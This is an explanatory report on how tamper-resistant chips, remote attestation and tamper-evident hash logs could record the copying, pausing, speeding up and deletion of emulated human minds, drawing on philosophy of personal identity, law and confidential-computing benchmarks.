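# Trusted-hardware logs of copying, pausing, speed-up and deletion of digital minds

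## Emulated minds and why their treatment is hard to see

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a particular person's mind as software. A laboratory would scan a brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that behaved in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody can do this yet. If it became possible, the owner of a computer could copy such a mind, pause it, run it faster than a living brain or delete it, and people outside the building would have no way of knowing. One possible remedy from computer security is to use chips that resist tampering by their own owners to record each of these events in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for such a log, so judging the idea mostly means applying results about today's servers and phones to a use their designers did not have in mind.

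### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that set the terms for the field, divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image every slice (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Software then traces the cells through the images and estimates their types, their connections and the strength of each connection. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders would not need to understand how a brain produces thought if they had a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. This depends on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that there is a level somewhere between the atom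 and the whole brain below which finer physical detail stops making a difference. They accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

What the computer then does fits in one line. Let x(t) be the emulation's state, meaning all the data needed to continue it from moment t, and let I(t) be its inputs at that moment, such as sights and sounds. The program computes

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t))

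and reads off the outputs, speech or movement for example, as O(t) = g(x(t)). Then it repeats the step with the new state. For an emulation, f has to match the brain's own internal dynamics. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer well but, if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, will probably invent one. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an emulation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got realistic fly walking out of a creature that makes no biological sense.

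Work on brain emulation is still at the stage of small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) presents a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that researchers estimate a mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) report that the paired measurements of structure and activity needed to turn a wiring map into a working model do not yet exist. Mineault (2026) responded to a run of online demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writing that "we have not uploaded flies".

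### Four ordinary operations

An emulation would be so exposed because everything that carries the person forward is in x(t), which is a file. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, or 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At the same rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need between one and three petabytes, which a single rack of disk drives can hold. A faithful emulation might need far more detail per neuron, which would make the file larger.

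The owner copies the emulation by duplicating its file and starting the program on the duplicate. The owner pauses it by not computing the next step, speeds it up by computing more steps per second, and deletes it by overwriting the file and every duplicate. These descriptions are approximate. Data-centre staff routinely do the equivalent to virtual machines, which are whole computers imitated in software.

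The emulation itself might not notice being paused, sped up or copied. Its next state depends on its present state and its inputs, not on how much time passes between steps. An emulation paused for a year in the middle of a sentence would finish the sentence when it resumed. It could learn of the gap only from its inputs, which the computer's owner supplies. Copying an emulation's file doesn't change the file either.

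Copying, pausing, speeding up or deleting an emulated person could harm them gravely. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal, so copying a mind in distress would double the distress. It also holds that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulation left running in isolation from Friday evening to Sunday evening would live through about five and a half years. A paused person might miss the rest of the lives of everyone they know, and a pause that never ends is hard to tell apart from death, even though nobody has deleted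 anything.

The same operations can also benefit a mind. A copy may be a backup against hardware failure, and Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a consenting mind from one computer to another need not be objectionable. A record that a mind was copied would not show whether the copy was made to protect the mind or to abduct it.

### The case for watching private machines

Bostrom and Shulman argue that digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created", imprisoned, copied against their will or murdered, all within one computer. They conclude that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including by monitoring privately owned machines. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home. They suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind with full access to the machine, which reports whether a crime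 is going on and then forgets everything else. Its code could be open for all sides to check. They add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

An inspector of this kind would read everything on the machine, and the machine's owner would have to trust it not to keep what it read. A log would expose much less, but also give a verifier much less evidence, because it need only record that an event took place, the time, and some identifier for the emulation involved.

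Bostrom and Shulman offer these propositions "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence. Some philosophers reject the premise. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind, however good the program's answers. Bostrom and Shulman reject the views they cite from Searle and Ned Block. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of the MIT researchers the McGovern Institute asked, allowed that a detailed brain simulation could in theory be conscious, but doubted that any present theory justifies trusting a measurement of consciousness. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The median estimate was 90 per cent that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and brain simulations were rated the most likely kind. As Caviola and Saad warn, the sample probably leans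 towards people who already take the idea seriously, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in neuroscience or philosophy at large.

The moral case for building a log depends on emulations being able to suffer or to lose something by dying, although how far an outsider could rely on the log does not. Even if emulations can do neither, there is a weaker case for a log, because a living person whose brain had been scanned might care a good deal about who was running the emulation and for what purpose.

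### Why a host would rather not be seen

In this report, the host is whoever controls the computers. Shulman and Bostrom expect harsh competition between hosts that sell the work of emulations. Copying is quick and cheap, so the supply of workers can grow until wages fall towards the cost of the hardware they run on. A host with one excellent, well-trained worker can fork it, which means starting further instances from the same state, and have a thousand such workers the same day. A rival that asks each worker's permission first will have fewer. Asking permission may not protect emulations for long either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that hosts could copy an unusually compliant individual until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass that has consented to everything.

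Hosts are also tempted to speed minds up, because running them faster lets a host deliver work before slower competitors. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that, up to speeds well above human speed, doubling a mind's speed would roughly double its hardware cost. If so, a year of subjective work costs about the same at any speed in that range.

A host can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a mature copy of a newer one, and Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure towards "very frequent erasure" of obsolete minds. Their argument gives a host more reason to stop running an old mind than to destroy its stored file, since storage is cheap compared with computation. A host would have reason to erase the file too if it worried that thieves could steal it, or that a court could one day run the mind and question it.

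If customers object to these practices or the law restricts them, a host that falsely claims to comply avoids the costs that an honest host bears. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, an essay on how rules for such minds might work, says protective rules could drive developers to other jurisdictions or lead them to conceal the features that trigger protection. However, a host that treated its emulations well would gain from being able to prove it, and might accept monitoring if its rivals were monitored too.

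### A record of events and a record of suffering

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a different sort of monitoring, called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Their starting problem is that nobody knows how to tell what an unfamiliar digital system feels, if it feels anything. They would therefore permit an advanced system only if it passes a test of functional connectedness. It must be possible to turn a normally functioning human into that system through a series of small replacements, such as swapping a neuron for a chip, without changing the fine-grained organisation at any step.

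The argument for the test starts by supposing that the human at one end of the series sees red and the system at the other end, in the same functional state, sees green. Somewhere in the series, the experience must change from red to green between two neighbouring members. Engineers could then switch a single subject back and forth across that point, and its experience would alternate between red and green while it sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find this implausible in a rational mind, so they conclude that the two ends probably have similar experiences, if the digital one has any. The system's functional states therefore give access to its experiences. Monitoring means tracking those states, and prevention means keeping the system out of the ones that accompany suffering in humans. Emulations suit this scheme better than other kinds of AI because they are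 designed to copy human organisation, though an emulation would still have to pass the test.

A log of copies, pauses, speeds and deletions records different facts from Saad and Bradley's monitor, which looks for signs of suffering. Someone worried about cruelty would want both. The log might show that an emulation ran for nine subjective years without a break, but not whether those years were happy. The monitor might register every sign of distress in that emulation but miss a second instance on a nearby machine. The monitor is also more intrusive, because it has to read a person's mind continuously, whereas the log can leave out the mind's contents.

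### Host, verifier and emulation

Such a log involves three parties. The host has the machines, the electricity and physical access to every chip, and usually has trade secrets to protect. The verifier is an outsider who wants evidence of what the host has done, such as a regulator, a customer, a relative or perhaps the living person whose brain was emulated. The emulation is the mind being copied, paused, sped up or deleted, and its interests may differ from the verifier's. It may want privacy from inspectors, a secret backup that the rules forbid, or to be deleted when the verifier would rather keep it.

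A verifier cannot reliably learn how a host treats an emulation by asking the emulation, because the host supplies its inputs I(t) and relays its outputs O(t) to the rest of the world. The host can show the emulation a false calendar. It can also rewind the emulation, which means restarting it from an earlier saved state, and repeat the verifier's question until it gets an answer it likes. The emulation will remember only the last attempt. Even honest answers from the emulation are therefore of little use to the verifier, who needs evidence that is protected when it passes through the host. Cryptography offers four basic tools for producing such evidence.

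A hash is a fixed-length number that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. The widely used procedure SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different one. Designers aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. A log could hold the hash of an emulation's state at noon on Tuesday without holding any of its memories, and anyone who later received the state could check that it was the same one. The hash would not show how many copies of that file existed.

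An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to scramble data, and in the simplest schemes the same key unscrambles them. A thief who takes an emulation's scrambled state without the key gets petabytes of unreadable data. But the key is tiny, so it is far easier to copy than the emulation, and anyone who has it can read every scrambled copy. Ordinary software must also unscramble the state before it can compute the next one, so encrypting the disk does not protect a running emulation from a host that can read the computer's memory.

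A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a particular key. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the message (in practice, its hash). Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A valid signature is evidence that someone with access to the private key signed those exact words, but not that the words are true. A host that holds the key can sign "no copies made" after making copies, so the proposals for trustworthy logs put the key inside a chip built to keep it from the chip's owner. Such a chip can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation.

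A random challenge stops a host from reusing an old signed message. Without it, a host could record a genuine message in January, delete the emulation in February and keep sending the January message for years. The verifier therefore picks a new random number, long enough that nobody could guess it in advance, and accepts only a signed reply that includes it. The reply shows that something with access to the private key was working after the verifier sent the number. Whether it also shows that the emulation was running depends on what software controls the key. The challenge cannot detect a copy hidden on a machine the verifier does not know about, because the verifier cannot challenge that machine.

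## What counts as copying, pausing, speeding up and deleting

Before a chip can record that a host copied or deleted an emulation, someone has to decide which changes inside a computer count as copying or deletion. Engineers have words for most of these changes, but there is no agreed way to apply them to a mind, and philosophers who write about duplicated minds don't specify what a log should record. A designer could start from the program x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), where t counts steps rather than seconds, and ask what a host can do to it.

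### What the machine does

An instance is one running execution of an emulation, unlike a stored state, x(t). A host can copy a state, start an instance from a state, stop an instance, or overwrite a state beyond recovery. The more familiar events combine these operations. A fork is a copy followed by a start, a pause is a stop that keeps the state, and an erasure is a stop followed by an overwrite. A rewind is an erasure followed by a start from an earlier save, so a host that rewinds an emulation from step 900 to step 600 destroys the memory of 300 steps, unless it saved x(900) first.

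Speed needs one more quantity. Let d be the subjective time that passes in each step. A host that computes k steps per second of clock time runs the emulation at a speed ratio of

r = k × d

If d is a millisecond, 1,000 steps per second is ordinary human speed and 20,000 steps per second gives a ratio of 20.

How much an emulation has lived through can differ from how much it remembers. The total experience on the host's machines is d times the number of steps computed across all instances. Leaving aside ordinary forgetting, one instance remembers d times the number of steps in the single chain of states from the first state to its present one. An emulation that runs to step 900, goes back to step 600 and runs on to step 1,000 has lived through 1,300 steps but remembers 1,000. A useful log must be detailed enough to recover both figures.

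| Event | Change in the machine | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a copy | The host writes x(t) to a second place and does not run it | Hash of the state, step number, location |
| Forking | The host starts a new instance from x(t) while the first continues | Labels for parent and child, step number of the split |
| Rewinding | The host discards x(t) and restarts from an earlier state | Both step numbers, and whether the host kept x(t) |
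| Pausing | The host stops computing steps and keeps x(t) | Clock time and step number at the stop and the restart |
| Changing speed | The host computes more or fewer steps per second | Clock time, step number, new ratio |
| Erasing one instance | The host stops it and overwrites its state, while another state of the emulation remains | Final step number, and which states remain |
| Erasing the last state | The host overwrites the only remaining state | Final step number, and the fate of every earlier copy |

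The final two rows describe the same physical act. A chip overwrites a file the same way whether or not another copy exists, so calling a copy the "last" one requires a complete history of every copy anyone has made.

### Backups, moves and slow runs

A backup that nobody runs computes no steps, so it adds no experience to the total. The log should still include it, because anyone who obtains it can start an instance, and because erasing every other copy does not fully delete the mind while the backup exists. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) imagines someone who makes backups before a dangerous climb, returns unhurt and finds them an expensive nuisance. Aaronson leaves open whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

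Many storage systems keep each file on several disks in case one fails, and a log that counted every disk as a new copy would fill with useless entries. One workable rule is to count a mirrored file as one stored state as long as a single encryption key protects all the disks, since whoever controls the key controls all of them.

Moving an emulation between machines is harder to classify. Data centres often move a running virtual machine by copying its memory across while it runs, halting it briefly to send whatever has changed, and then starting it at the destination. For an emulation, this would be a copy, a very short pause and an erasure. Step numbers distinguish such a move from a fork. Only one instance ever ran if the old machine stopped at step 5,000 and the new one started from there. If the old machine carried on to step 5,200, two instances existed for a while, and the host then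 erased one that had 200 steps of its own. Bostrom and Shulman tolerate consensual moves between computers, which plainly includes the first case, but it is less clear that it includes the second.

There is no natural boundary between running slowly and pausing. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), a study of how US law might treat AI systems that qualified as persons, points out that digital systems work in clock cycles and so are always pausing between steps. It treats switching such a system off as a longer pause. If a host slows an emulation a millionfold, one subjective second takes about eleven and a half days, and one subjective hour takes 114 years. The emulation is still running, but its family would see no difference from a pause. A host that had to report every pause could avoid doing so by computing one step a day. The remedy is for the log to record the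 step count at regular intervals, whatever the host says it is doing, and for the law to decide how slow a run must be to count as a pause.

Losing the last encryption key can amount to deletion, even though the whole encrypted state is still on the disk. It would no longer count as deletion if someone found a spare key or broke the encryption, and a host can't easily show that no spare exists. A running emulation could be an exception. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson relays a puzzle about fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A host could run a whole emulation this way with the only key in another galaxy, and Aaronson asks whether the emulation would be conscious. By the definitions in the table, it is a running instance that nobody can talk to, and losing the key would not stop it.

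### One experience or two

If a host runs an emulation twice from the same state with the same inputs, the two runs go through identical steps. Bostrom and Shulman's rule that two runs double the experience covers this case, provided the runs are independent. The argument for the rule comes from Nick Bostrom's earlier paper *Quantity of Experience* (2006), which calls this view Duplication and the opposing view Unification. Under Unification, two brains in the same state share a single experience.

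Bostrom's main argument against Unification is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to making the copy. Bostrom also says cosmological data make it quite likely that the universe is infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, torturing a person would then add no suffering to the universe, because an identical brain would already be suffering elsewhere.

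Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. Measurements put the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers will by chance misread it as 3.1. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence only because far more observers get the true figure than the false one. If identical experiences merged, each possible experience of either reading would exist only once, so neither reading would be more common.

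Bostrom takes the case for Unification from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensations. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. No single swap moves a person who started as one of the brains, but that person finishes at the other end, so Zuboff seems to conclude that they were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

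I find this reply adequate, but Bostrom's own moral argument shows that Unification is intolerable rather than that it is false.

 Bostrom allows that practical consequences like these may be part of what the claim means.

In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent leaves open whether living the same life N times is N times as valuable as living it once, and whether it matters if the lives run side by side or one after another. To keep the lives identical, Kent imagines each emulation in a sealed computer with a simulated world, where any chance events come from the same prepared string of random numbers. Scanning one brain and copying the result would probably cost less than scanning N brains, so a society that valued repeated lives as highly as different ones would have reason to fill its computers with copies of one person.

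The dispute between Duplication and Unification affects how an outsider could check a log. An inspector could load a saved state, feed in the recorded inputs and see whether the same final state comes out. If Duplication is true, this replay creates the person's experiences a second time, so replaying a day of torture to confirm the record would cause another day of torture. If Unification is true, the replay adds no experience.

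Hosts may also run identical steps to catch errors. Aaronson asks whether a computer that runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote creates three conscious minds. To decide such cases, Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise to make two thinner computers. Drawing an imaginary line down each wire changes nothing, and neither does separating two halves that are already insulated from each other. The second stream of experience must therefore begin when the insulation is added, because each half could then respond to a different input independently. If duplicated components rejoin after every elementary operation, there is still only one computation.

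By this test, two machines that check each other after every elementary operation run one instance, while two that compare results once an hour run two instances, so the log would need to record how often they compare. Bostrom accepts that some cases fall in between, such as insulation that lets signals through at random, and that a system might produce a fractional number of minds, such as 0.85. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, includes this puzzle. It also describes a case in which one computer alternates between the steps of separate processes, and raises the question of whether their experiences would blend.

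One reason to attach log entries to instances rather than machines is that a machine may alternate between several processes. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) notes the same difficulty in counting AI systems that developers can clone or fork, since one piece of hardware may run several of them. Counting basic computations avoids this problem, but someone then has to interpret the counts. That is easier for an emulation, because each step covers a known amount of subjective time.

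A log can serve both sides of the dispute if it records every run separately, with hashes of its states and inputs. A reader who accepts Unification can then count matching runs as one. If the log merged matching runs from the start, a reader who accepts Duplication could not recover the separate runs.

### Erasing a mind that has a backup

Aaronson would prosecute the deletion of an emulation's last copy as murder, but regards deleting a copy that has a backup as "at worst like property damage". This is because he opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He sees it as an advantage that people can apply this rule without first settling whether emulations are conscious.

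The rule is part of a larger speculation, which Aaronson explores without claiming it is true, that quantum physics may make it impossible to copy a living brain exactly. In the later talk, Aaronson suggests that a system anyone can copy and reverse might not be conscious at all, and that a host could rewind such a system to undo torture as well as the memory of it. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, the torture would still have happened. A log should never subtract steps after a rewind, because a reader who agrees with Aaronson can subtract them later.

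A backup also goes out of date. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) argues that a person and their replica start to diverge as soon as their experiences differ, even if one sees a 0 and the other a 1 in otherwise identical experiments. Replication turns one person into two. If an instance has run for ten subjective years since its last backup, deleting it would destroy ten years of memories. By Aaronson's own principle this is a serious loss, and "property damage" fits only when the backup is nearly current. The log should therefore record how much subjective time separates an erased instance from the closest surviving state.

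Even a perfect backup may not help the instance that the host erases. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) considers a twin identical to him down to the molecule. If someone killed Chalmers, he would still die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. Being exactly like a person is therefore not the same as being that person. Chalmers is writing about moving a mind from a brain to a computer, but the same reasoning applies to two running instances and implies that erasing either one kills somebody.

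Some views of personal identity avoid this conclusion. On the view Chalmers takes from Derek Parfit, a person who splits in two survives as both, in the sense that matters, without being identical to either. Someone who forked yesterday could then say they will survive through whichever instance remains, though this is less comforting to an instance that has since built a life of its own. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Whether someone survives would then depend on what else exists, which some people find unacceptable.

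Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person can survive destructive uploading, but is not sure. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. A log needs an entry for every erased instance, because recording only the erasure of last states would assume an answer to whether the person survives.

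### Suspension and deletion in law

Alexander and Simon ask whether US law could require an off-switch in an AI system that it recognised as a natural person, the legal category for humans. They do not argue that any current system qualifies. They assume that such a person would have a right to continuity of existence, which might include a persistent state, a single unified identity and protection from permanent deletion. A pause that preserves everything would infringe none of these, whereas deletion would be equivalent to the death penalty. A pause does restrict liberty, but governments already do this through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial, as long as they follow due process.

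The difference between pausing and deletion matters because courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that will work. If a pause would protect the public, deletion is hard to justify. Alexander and Simon add that a suspended system does not suffer or give up future opportunities, so it loses even less from a pause than a person, who still ages, loses from sleep. This claim is too strong for an emulation with human relatives, who would keep ageing during the pause. Who orders the pause also matters, because due process restrains governments, and a private host that pauses an emulation to save electricity has no public danger to weigh against the emulation's liberty.

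Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They propose regular reviews, perhaps requiring the government to justify each extension, and an agent to represent the suspended person, who cannot speak for themselves. A log entry for a pause should therefore give its start time, the authority for it and the date of the next review. The host should also have to show repeatedly that it still holds the person's state, and the agent would be an obvious choice to verify this.

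The host must also preserve the right data. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its publicly released AI models as an existing example of this kind of suspension. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they don't include any conversation in progress. Keeping only the weights would be like keeping an emulation's original brain scan and discarding everything the person had lived through since.

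### One day in a log

For example, an emulation, A, runs for 6 hours at a ratio of 1. The host forks it to make two more instances, B and C, and runs all three at a ratio of 20 for 2 hours. It then erases B and C, pauses A for 4 hours, and runs A at a ratio of 1 for the remaining 12 hours of the day.

| Clock hour | Log entry | Subjective hours since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start A at ratio 1 | 0 |
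| 6 | Fork A to make B and C; run all three at ratio 20 | 6 |
| 8 | Erase B and C; pause A | 3 × 40 = 120 |
| 12 | Resume A at ratio 1 | 0 |
| 24 | Record A's step count | 12 |

A verifier finds the total by multiplying each instance's speed ratio by the clock hours it ran and adding the results, which gives 6 + 120 + 12 = 138 subjective hours. A remembers 6 + 40 + 12 = 58 of them. B and C lived the other 80 between the fork and their erasure. The verifier can check the ratios against step counts. If each step covers a millisecond of subjective time, the three instances should have computed 496.8 million steps in total.

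Whether those 80 hours were separate experiences depends on the inputs. If B and C did different work from A, both sides of the duplication dispute agree on 138 hours, and 80 hours of memories are gone unless the host saved them. If all three instances received identical inputs, a believer in Unification would count only 58 hours and say nothing was lost. The verifier needs the input hashes to tell which case occurred.

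If the log omits the change to ratio 20, the total is 24 subjective hours in a 24-hour day, which looks ordinary. Without the pause, A seems to have run at ratio 20 for another 4 hours, and the total rises to 218. Without the erasures, B and C seem to have kept running at ratio 20 until the end of the day, and the total rises to 778. If the host leaves out both the fork and the erasures, the total is 58 hours, which is exactly what A remembers, so A's honest testimony would support the false record.

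## How trusted hardware writes a record that cannot be quietly changed

A host that writes its own log can leave out a fork and two erasures, as in the 58-hour record above, and sign the result. To prevent this, the entries would have to come from software the host cannot alter, running on a chip it cannot imitate, and go into a record it cannot rewrite. Such chips and records already exist. Cloud customers use the chips to keep their data from cloud companies, and browser makers use the records to catch false website certificates. The design below, which combines them to record what happens to an emulation, is an inference from the separate parts.

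### How a chip proves which software it has loaded

Remote attestation starts in the factory. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing and that a host might use to run an emulation. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. NVIDIA publishes few details about the rest of the process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver software.

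1. The chip starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks and loads the next layer of built-in software, or firmware. The chip then mixes its factory secret with hashes of the firmware to make a new key pair, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a dishonest host could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
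3. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge. The chip returns a report containing the challenge and 64 measurements, each a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of the correct hashes for that firmware version and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

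In NVIDIA's scheme, the verifier in these steps is a program running in a protected area of the host computer's main processor, so an outsider has to check the processor first. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel's processors. The processor reports hashes of the software it loaded into the protected area, a separate enclave signs the report, and the outsider checks the signature against Intel's certificates. Once the outsider knows that the protected area contains a trustworthy verifier, they can rely on its result for the GPU.

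A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded this exact software when it started. It doesn't show that the software is trustworthy, because a hash only identifies a program. Someone the verifier trusts has to read the source code and confirm that compiling it gives the same hash. The report also gives little evidence of what has happened since the chip started. If an intruder exploits a bug in a running program, the launch hash stays the same. To detect a host that swaps the firmware between checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware, and challenges at random times that the chip must answer quickly.

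A report also doesn't show how many instances of an emulation exist. A host with 10,000 genuine chips could run the same approved software on all of them and show the verifier a valid report from only one.

### What the hardware protects and what it costs

Intel's early enclaves, called SGX, isolated a single program from the rest of the computer. Developers found them hard to use, and many existing programs would not run in them. Newer Intel and AMD processors protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. They encrypt the memory of this confidential virtual machine with a key that the host's software never holds. Starting with the H100 generation, NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs by encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU and blocking the host from the GPU's memory.

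Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area from outside. With protection off, about 8 per cent returned a value. With protection on, 1,042 positions (0.02 per cent) did, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those are for. They also found, and reported to NVIDIA, that the host could see and change some unencrypted bookkeeping around management commands, which might let it repeat, reorder or drop some of those commands. Before relying on such a chip to log an emulation, a designer would need to show that such tampering could not skip or repeat the emulation's steps.

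A confidential virtual machine keeps out people who control the computer from outside, but not an administrator who can log in to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that staff who manage cloud software with Kubernetes, a widely used tool, can open a command line inside the protected machine and read its contents. A host with this access could copy an emulation out of memory without making a log entry. ENCLAVEX disables the functions that dump memory to a file, hashes the application itself, and releases decryption keys only if the hash matches the owner's policy. An emulation would need at least this much protection, and preferably a virtual machine with no administrator login.

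One confidential virtual machine can now protect several GPUs at once. The H100 computer that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran eight newer B200 GPUs together and encrypted the links between them.

Eight B200 chips still have far too little memory for a human brain. Each has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold about 1.5 terabytes, roughly what a simplified mouse brain needs. The one to three petabytes for a human brain would take about 5,500 to 16,000 chips, or some 700 to 2,000 computers with eight chips each. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between computers, but they explain why it is harder. With protection on, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so data takes a slower route through the main processors at both ends. A new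 standard called TDISP would bring network cards inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers for it had not yet shipped on their system.

Asad and Grunseid measured the cost by running the same AI work on the same computer with protection on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running an AI model on one GPU, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Running a larger model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
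| Running the same larger model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | About 10 to 13% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with unpatched software | About 34 to 39% |

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger slowdown on an H200, an older chip, where protection cut a language model's output by 35 to 63 per cent. Software settings may explain much of the gap, since Asad and Grunseid's system also lost more than a third of its speed before they patched its software. They didn't time attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine.

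Nobody has measured how much this protection would slow an emulation, but the slowdown would depend on the same two delays. With protection on, each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and links between GPUs lose roughly 10 to 18 per cent of their capacity. Suppose each step of an emulation simulates one millisecond and needs 180 commands, about as many as a language model needs for each piece of text it produces. The commands alone would add 2.2 milliseconds to every step, so the emulation could not keep up with real time. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by packing the whole step into one prepared command, which cuts the added time to about 1 per cent of the millisecond.

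At a speed ratio of 20, however, the computer has only 50 microseconds for each step, and 12 microseconds is about a quarter of that. The host would have a reason to pack many steps into one command, which would leave the processor no chance to intervene between them. A logging rule has to account for this batching.

### A log that nobody can rewrite

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before it. If a host alters entry 500, the entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 501, and so on through the log until the final hash changes too. A verifier who saved yesterday's final hash can therefore detect the change.

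The drawback of a hash chain is that the verifier has to work through every entry between the one in question and the end of the log. Proving that one randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents an alternative, the history tree, which needs about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

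To build a history tree, the log's operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left child, right child)

The operator hashes each log entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, level by level, until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator sends the entry with an inclusion proof, which contains the neighbouring hash at each level below the root. The verifier combines these with the entry's hash in order and checks that the result equals the root. Each level has half as many hashes as the level below, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

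The verifier also needs to know that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday and has seven today, and the verifier kept yesterday's root. The operator sends five hashes: one covering entries 1 and 2, one each for entries 3 and 4, one covering entries 5 and 6, and one for entry 7. The verifier recomputes yesterday's root from the first two hashes and today's root from all five. If both match, the operator has added four entries without changing the first three. This is called a consistency proof, and the verifier can check it without reading any entries.

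Crosby and Wallach's log could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, or 10,500 if other machines produced the signatures, which is ample for forks and pauses. Making sure that somebody checks the log is harder. An operator who knows that nobody will ask about an entry can change it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach therefore want whoever submits an entry to send the new root to outside auditors at once, and they assume at least one auditor is honest.

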